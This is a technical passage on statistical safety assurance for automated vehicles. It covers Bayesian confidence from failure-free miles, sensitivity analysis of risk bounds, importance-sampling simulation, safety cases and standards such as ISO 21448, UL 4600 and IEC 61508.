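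After a failure, the result also depends on how much the prior evidence excludes. If that evidence does not let the assessor single out pfds below about 2.2 in 10,000, no number of further successes can restore the 99 percent claim about the next 46 demands, because under the worst prior a system too unreliable for the claim can account for the whole record.

### Miles for automated vehicles

For automated vehicles, analysts often treat each mile as one test and count fatality events, which are crashes that kill at least one person. The US rate in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If miles are independent, showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle's rate is no higher requires about 275 million miles without a fatality event. For a target rate of 1 per 10 billion miles, it would require about 30 billion such miles.

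Prior evidence can reduce these distances. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Suppose the required limit is 1 fatality event in 100 million miles and the engineering goal is 1 in 10 billion. With 90 percent prior confidence that the car meets the goal, conservative Bayesian inference requires about 75 million failure-free miles to reach 95 percent posterior confidence that it meets the limit. The distance rises to about 300 million miles with 50 percent prior confidence and about 520 million with 10 percent.

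Doubt about independence also limits how much confidence failure-free miles can provide. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal and a 5 percent probability of positive dependence, posterior confidence never reaches 95 percent. If the probability of dependence is only 1 percent, posterior confidence reaches 95 percent after about 89 million failure-free miles.

A single fatality event changes the calculation even if the miles are known to be independent. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below one fatality event per million billion miles, because a tyre or engine could always fail. After a fatality event, the worst prior assigns this minimum rate to a system that meets the goal, which makes the event almost impossible for such a system. With 90 percent prior confidence in the goal, restoring 95 percent confidence then takes about 1.7 billion miles in total. An assessor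 who could justify a higher minimum rate would need fewer miles.

### Software updates and changing conditions

These calculations apply to one version of the software in unchanging conditions, but manufacturers update their cars while testing them. Zhao and colleagues account for a major update or a move to another country by using separate failure rates for the periods before and after the change. The assessor states a belief about how the two rates are related, and the method uses the worst joint prior consistent with that belief.

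A simple bound limits how much confidence is lost when a controller is updated. With 99 percent confidence in the old version and a 1 percent chance that the update made it worse, confidence in the new version is at least 98 percent. After ten such updates, this lower bound falls to 89 percent unless new driving adds evidence. The 1 percent needs its own justification, since retraining a network can improve its average performance while creating a new fault.

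A change in conditions, such as a fleet's first snow, can be harder to notice than an update. Extrapolating from past improvement does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the automated system.

### Missing detail in operating records

An operating record may also lack details that affect the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They compare assessors who know which type of failure occurred with assessors who know only the number of failures.

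All the assessors need the same number of successes while the monitor works perfectly, but the numbers they need can differ greatly after one failure. In one example, the assessors start with 90 percent confidence in the engineering target and reach 95 percent after about 900 billion successful decisions. The monitor then fails once. To return to 95 percent, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't.

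Knowing the type of failure allows a more pessimistic explanation. If the monitor missed a danger, that is strong evidence that it is bad under the worst prior, in which a good monitor almost never misses dangers and nearly all its errors are unnecessary interventions. The figure of 10 trillion depends on each type of failure having a probability of at least 1 in a million billion. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two types combined, a good monitor might never miss a danger, in which case no number of successes would restore confidence after a miss.

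Ignoring the type of failure is therefore not cautious when records are incomplete. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst case for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence. For two failures of unknown type, this means considering three cases: two missed dangers, two unnecessary interventions, or one of each. Better records would narrow the possibilities but can be difficult to produce. If the monitor makes the car brake, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

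Salako and Muhammad also tested the effect of doubts about independence in a model with both types of failure. As in the Klotz model, conservative confidence rose and then fell towards zero as successes accumulated.

### Expanding a fleet in stages

Since evidence accumulates only through use, an operator can start with a small fleet and expand it as the record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a method of this kind that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed in 2022. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to find a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period. Each period of safe operation raises the bound for the next one.

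The size of each step matters. Consider a simple emergency-stop system that has a 90 percent prior probability of containing no faults and has worked for 1 million miles. Assuming independent miles, the 2025 formula for future demands gives these lower limits on the probability that it continues without a failure:

| Further distance | Lowest probability of no failure |
|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 99.6% |
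| 1 million miles | 97.4% |
| 10 million miles | 92.7% |

The percentages depend on the ratio of future to past miles, so after 10 million safe miles, the lower limit for the next 1 million is also 99.6 percent. An operator who wants to keep the risk of each step below 0.4 percent can therefore expand in steps of about a tenth of the distance already driven. Small steps let the operator stop after a failure before many more cars are exposed to the same fault, though they do not make the software safer.

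The table would not apply to the whole car, because learned perception cannot plausibly be free of faults. The operator would have to replace the 90 percent belief with limits on the failure rate, which usually give weaker predictions. Miles from different cars may also be dependent, because one storm can expose a weakness that the whole fleet shares. Expanding the fleet within one city adds miles but few new conditions, so an operator who plans to enter a snowier region needs to start with a separate, small stage there.

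## Testing sensitivity and justifying the margin

Driving in one city without a failure leaves many of the assumptions behind a risk bound untested, so engineers also need to know how wrong each assumption can be before the system misses its safety target.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis recalculates a result with altered assumptions. For a safety bound, it takes four steps:

1. List every assumption that affects the result, including those that set a quantity to zero, such as independence.
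2. Relax each assumption by a stated amount that the evidence cannot rule out, and recompute the bound.
3. Relax all the assumptions together.
4. Find the break-even value of each assumption, at which the risk reaches the target.

Suppose a car makes one emergency stop per drive and may crash on at most 1 drive in 100,000. Its bound adds three risks:

- Both of its detectors miss the obstacle. Each misses 1 obstacle in 2,000, and the engineers assume that the misses are independent, so the risk is 0.25 in a million.
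- The distance error exceeds the safety margin of 1 metre. For a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the risk is 0.29 in a million.
- The car drives into dense fog, which it is supposed to avoid. This happens on 1 drive in 200,000 and ends in a crash one time in ten, so the risk is 0.5 in a million.

The total is about one in a million, a tenth of the target limit. The table shows the effect of relaxing one assumption at a time. The beta factor β accounts for common causes that disable both detectors.

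| Assumption | Original value | Relaxed value | Total risk per million drives | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta factor | 0 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 0.018 |
| Miss rate of each detector | 1 in 2,000 | 50 percent higher | 1.3 | 1 in 330 |
| Standard deviation of the distance error | 0.2 m | 0.22 m | 3.5 | 0.234 m |
| Drives into dense fog | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 1 in 10,600 |
| Chance of a crash in fog | 10% | 20% | 1.5 | None |

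Each change on its own leaves the risk below the limit of 10 in a million. Adding the five separate increases to the original risk gives 9.8 in a million, still below the limit. But relaxing all five assumptions together gives 12.8, because some of the changes multiply each other's effects. For example, the larger beta factor applies to a larger number of detector failures.

The break-even values show that the engineers need better evidence about the beta factor. A beta factor of 0.018 is enough to miss the target, and the values that Bourne and colleagues reported for other equipment started at 0.07. The engineers don't need to study the chance of a crash in fog further while the other assumptions hold, because even if a crash were certain, the total would be only 5.5 in a million. Salako and Muhammad make the same point about an assessor's beliefs before testing: any value in the plausible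 range will do if the result barely changes across it.

### How small a shift breaks the claim

The break-even calculation can also apply to a whole probability distribution. With a computed risk of one in a million and a target of 1 in 100,000, a Kullback–Leibler shift of 0.000014 nats is enough to invalidate the claim that the risk is below the target. Such a shift can turn nine safe drives in a million into crashes while leaving the relative frequencies of all other outcomes unchanged.

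A typical data set cannot distinguish a crash rate of 1 in 100,000 drives from 1 in a million. A car with the higher rate completes 10,000 test drives without a crash 90 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a car with the lower rate. Excluding the higher rate with 99 percent confidence takes about 460,000 independent drives without a crash. Such a test would show directly that the car meets the target, so the engineers would no longer need the computed risk. Measuring a continuous error instead of counting crashes does not avoid the problem, because no finite sample limits the divergence between the true and assumed distributions unless the analyst assumes something about the true distribution's shape.

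Structural knowledge can make the amount of testing manageable. If the distance error is Gaussian and the margin gives a risk of one in a million, the standard deviation has to grow by 11 percent before the risk reaches 1 in 100,000. About 250 independent measurements can rule out that much growth with 99 percent confidence if their standard deviation matches the assumed one. The Gaussian assumption therefore replaces nearly all of the 460,000 drives, so its justification needs to be as strong as the evidence those drives would provide.

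Physical limits are easier to defend. If a plausibility check rejects every distance error above 1 metre, increasing the margin from 0.95 to 1 metre removes this risk under any shift that stays within the limit. The engineers then have to show that the check works. Smoothness helps much as the slope limit does in LoSBO, because limiting the braking delay also limits how far any drive can move towards a crash.

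### Probability boxes and correlation sweeps

A probability box is a pair of cumulative distribution functions that enclose every distribution the analyst considers possible. The paired overbounds used in satellite navigation have this form. Suppose the distance error is Gaussian with a mean between −0.05 and 0.05 metres and a standard deviation between 0.18 and 0.22 metres. The probability of an error above 1 metre then lies between 2.7 in a billion and 7.9 in a million. An analyst who averaged over the possible means and standard deviations would get a single number between these limits, without learning how high the probability could be.

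Boxes for separate errors don't specify how the errors depend on each other, so analysts often repeat the calculation for a range of correlations. For example, two Gaussian errors might each have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and their sum must stay below 0.7 metres.

| Correlation | Risk per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.35 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 27 |
| 1 | 233 |

For a target of 10 in a million, the break-even correlation is about 0.35. Sweeping the correlation up to 1 still misses the worst case, a failure probability of 465 in a million. This occurs if both errors exceed 0.33 metres on the same 465 occasions in a million and, within those occasions, the largest values of one coincide with the smallest of the other. Perfect correlation produces fewer failures because it pairs the largest errors with each other, when a smaller second error would have been enough to cross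 the limit.

Correlation is also a poor measure of rare shared faults. Suppose the two errors are independent except on 1 frame in 10,000, when a fault adds 0.5 metres to both. If the ordinary errors are small on those frames, the sum exceeds 0.7 metres nearly every time, so the risk is close to 100 in a million. Yet the fault raises the correlation to only about 0.0025. An analyst who varied the correlation from 0 to 0.1 in a Gaussian model would consider that range generous and still miss the fault.

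### When a test finds no dependence

A test with 10,000 obstacles is unlikely to show whether two detectors fail independently. At the break-even beta factor of 0.018, both detectors miss the same obstacle about 9 times in a million, so the test has a 91 percent chance of containing no joint miss, compared with 99.8 percent if the detectors are independent. Because these chances are so close, a statistical test that finds no dependence mainly reflects the lack of failures.

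Engineers would need to test about 500,000 obstacles to have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one joint miss at the break-even value. Replaying recorded failures of the first detector takes less testing. If the second detector catches the obstacle in all of 250 such failures, engineers can exclude the break-even value with 99 percent confidence, provided the failures are independent and typical of those in service. If all 250 come from one foggy afternoon, they may provide little more evidence than a single failure.

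### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can produce failures much faster than driving, but ordinary simulation is slow when they are rare. Estimating a risk of one in a million to within about 1 percent takes roughly 10 billion runs. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent by drawing runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, and corrects for this with weights:

estimated risk = (1/N) · sum over failed runs of p(run)/q(run)

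Here N is the number of runs and p is the distribution whose risk the analyst wants to know.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this method to a car that follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and must brake when the leading car stops. They replaced the camera and detector with a perception error model, a small network that predicts the chance of detection from features such as the other vehicle's type and position. They trained it on a YOLO detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real traffic images.

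| Proposal | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary simulation) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection rate fixed at 50 percent | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection rate fixed at 50 percent | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive proposal, which Innes and Ramamoorthy trained in ten rounds of 100 runs, leaves the detector almost unchanged at long distances and makes it fail more often where a miss is dangerous. The fixed proposal produces more crashes, but most of those runs include many early misses that do not affect the outcome and make the run extremely improbable under the error model. If the adaptive estimate is right, the fixed proposal's estimate from 100 runs is too low by about 33 orders of magnitude. Its reported standard error was only 18 percent of the estimate and so did not reveal the problem. The adaptive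 estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of about three quarters of its value, and ordinary simulation is too slow to check it.

Importance sampling can also miss a failure mode. Suppose a car crashes because of late detection once in 100 million drives and because of a faulty lane change once in 100,000. If the proposal distribution produces late-detection crashes in half the runs and lane-change crashes in one run in a million, 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain only late-detection crashes. The estimated crash risk is then about 1 in 100 million with a standard error of 3 percent, while the true risk is a thousand times higher. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original distribution would prevent extreme weights, but those 100 runs would almost certainly contain no lane-change crashes. Engineers have a better chance of finding the missed failure mode if they start several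 searches from different kinds of failure, including those identified by hazard analysis.

The error model matters even more than the proposal. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that theirs omits weather, time of day and reflections. It also treats misses as independent given the listed features. If low sun hid the leading car throughout one approach in a million, and each of those approaches ended in a crash, the risk would be 200 million times their estimate. A sensitivity analysis should therefore repeat the simulation with altered error models, such as one in which misses persist. Analysts can often reuse the stored runs instead, by replacing p in the weights with the altered model's probabilities, but only if those runs include the kinds of failure that the altered model makes more likely.

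### Defending the margin in a safety case

Engineers present these calculations in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) criticises earlier safety cases for leaving a gap between claims about the vehicle and claims about its components. One template contains a limit on crashes per million miles and a detection rate for traffic lights, without showing how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

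Their own template closes the gap with bounded probabilities. It sets a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides that limit among hazardous patterns, such as failing to see an oncoming vehicle before a left turn. It then splits each pattern's limit into the frequency of the situation, the frequency of the misperception and the chance that a crash follows. Suppose a car turns left in front of an oncoming vehicle on one drive in ten, fails to see the vehicle for long enough to risk a crash on 1 in 100,000 of those turns, and crashes in half of those cases. The risk from this pattern is 0.5 in a million per drive.

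The argument is deductive down to the individual limits, so only the evidence for each limit relies on generalising from test results. The template states its assumptions separately, including that all other components work as designed. An engineer who expects the camera to fail occasionally therefore has to add that risk.

For each assumption behind a margin, a useful record also names the person or team responsible for it, the conditions in which it is valid and the monitor that checks it during operation. The owner has to reopen the argument when, for example, a supplier changes the camera. For the car with two detectors, the record might look like this:

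| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Valid for | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of distance error at most 0.22 m | Independent measurements in each type of weather, plus a justification of the Gaussian shape | Perception team | The tested camera, up to 50 m | Comparison with radar |
| Beta factor at most 0.01 | About 460 failures of one detector, all caught by the other | System safety team | The tested software versions | Obstacles that first appear at close range |
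| At most 1 drive in 100,000 enters dense fog | Weather records and tests of the visibility sensor | Fleet operator | The present service area | Visibility sensor |

The monitor for the beta factor has to look for later signs that both detectors missed the obstacle, because comparing their outputs shows no disagreement when both miss it. The car may already be in danger by the time those signs appear.

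### What current standards ask for

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that can arise even when no part is broken, such as when a detector performs poorly in fog. ISO (2022) describes it as a general argument framework with guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk from inadequate specifications or performance. According to Salako and Muhammad, the standard calls for design, verification and validation measures, and for activities during operation. The 2022 edition is still the published one, although ISO had a working draft of a revision in July 2026.

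UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision and is built around a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added driverless lorries.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets bands of permitted failure rates called safety integrity levels. For systems that act on demand, the strictest band runs from 1 failure in 100,000 demands to 1 in 10,000. The second edition, from 2010, remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The new Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions, and IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on it. IEC is also revising the guidance in Part 7 on "proven in use", the claim that past operation shows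 a component to be reliable.

A developer who follows all three standards still has to choose and justify error distributions. The planned requirements on common causes would make it harder to use a beta factor of zero without explaining why.

### Monitoring several assumptions at once

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues combine the outputs of several assumption monitors, like those proposed for the underwater vehicle, into one confidence value. If the system needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest method is to multiply their confidence values, so two readings of 0.9 give 0.81.

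The product is reliable only under several conditions. Each monitor must be calibrated, so that an assumption holds in about 90 percent of the cases with a reading of 0.9. The two assumptions must be independent once the combined value is known. Each monitor must also capture everything that the combined value reveals about its assumption. If both monitors are accurate to within e at every reading, the guarantee for a product of x is

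P( both assumptions hold ) ≥ (x − e)², for x ≥ e

With x = 0.81 and e = 0.05, the guaranteed probability is only 0.58. Ruchkin and colleagues prove the guarantee for two assumptions and leave cases with more than two to future work.

They describe independence as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But as with failures over a mission, the effect of a shared cause depends on how the assumptions combine. If all of them must hold, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities more conservative. Assuming independence is dangerous when only one needs to hold, as with redundant sensors.

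Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but in the worst range of readings it exceeded the observed rate of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in both tests. Calibrating the monitors more cautiously fixed this overestimate for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped for the car, whose second monitor became less conservative at readings above 90 percent. They suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about whether a system is safe.

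With errors of this size, a monitor cannot be the only support for a target of 1 in 100,000, but it can still reduce one part of the risk. If a visibility sensor safely stops the car on 90 percent of the drives that would otherwise enter dense fog, the fog risk in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in a million. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the sensor detects at least 90 percent of fog takes only 44 independent successes in a row.

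### What stacked margins cost

Each team that works on a vehicle may add its own allowance. A car that travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and must stay 5 metres from an obstacle has to start braking 30 metres away. That distance grows to 58 metres if one team allows for a speed 5 percent higher, another for a wet road that makes the braking distance 1.5 times as long, a third for a half-second delay and a fourth for a distance error of 1 metre.

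At that range, the artificial detector in Cleaveland and colleagues' 2025 study would detect the obstacle only 9 percent of the time, and no braking rule can make up for a missed detection. To stop within 35 metres with the same allowances, the car would have to slow from 72 to about 52 kilometres per hour.

Combining every allowance at its limit may be far more cautious than the target requires. If conditions reach each of the first three limits once in 100 drives, they reach all three together once in a million drives under independence, but once in 100 drives under complete dependence. Engineers who want to reduce the combined margin therefore need evidence about dependence, such as records of brake delays on wet roads.

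Caution can also create risks. A sensitive monitor may hand control to a backup system or stop the car in traffic, where another vehicle can hit it from behind. Suppose a monitor removes a collision risk of 0.9 in a million but stops the car on 1 drive in 100, and 1 stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision. The stops add a risk of 10 in a million, which equals the entire target. The bound should include the fallback mode as a separate source of risk, with its own assumptions about traffic and road conditions.

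### Where to spend caution

These drawbacks are a reason to apply extra caution to the assumptions that most affect the bound. In the example with two detectors, relaxing all five assumptions gave a risk of 12.8 in a million. Halving the relaxed beta factor to 0.005 reduces the risk to 9.1, which meets the target. Eliminating the distance error would leave slightly more than 10, and eliminating fog would leave 10.8. A team with time for one improvement should therefore work on the causes that disable both detectors, perhaps by giving the detectors different sensors and training data.

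The weakness of this argument is that the sensitivities come from the same model as the bound. If the distance error follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian, with the same standard deviation of 0.2 metres, it exceeds the 1-metre margin on 1,600 drives in a million. The distance error then dominates the risk, and halving the beta factor makes almost no difference. Adding 20 centimetres to the margin, which nearly eliminates the Gaussian risk, reduces the Student-t risk by only 41 percent. Any cause that the model omits also has zero sensitivity, however dangerous it is.

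Engineers can partly answer this objection by repeating the analysis with models that differ in structure, such as one with heavy tails and another with persistent misses. An improvement that helps under all of them is a safer choice than one that ranks first under a single model. Engineers can also reserve part of the permitted risk for causes that no model includes. In the example, reserving half of that risk lowers the break-even beta factor from 0.018 to 0.008. The sensitivity analysis cannot determine how much to reserve, but engineers could start from records of how often similar systems failed for reasons missing from their original analysis.
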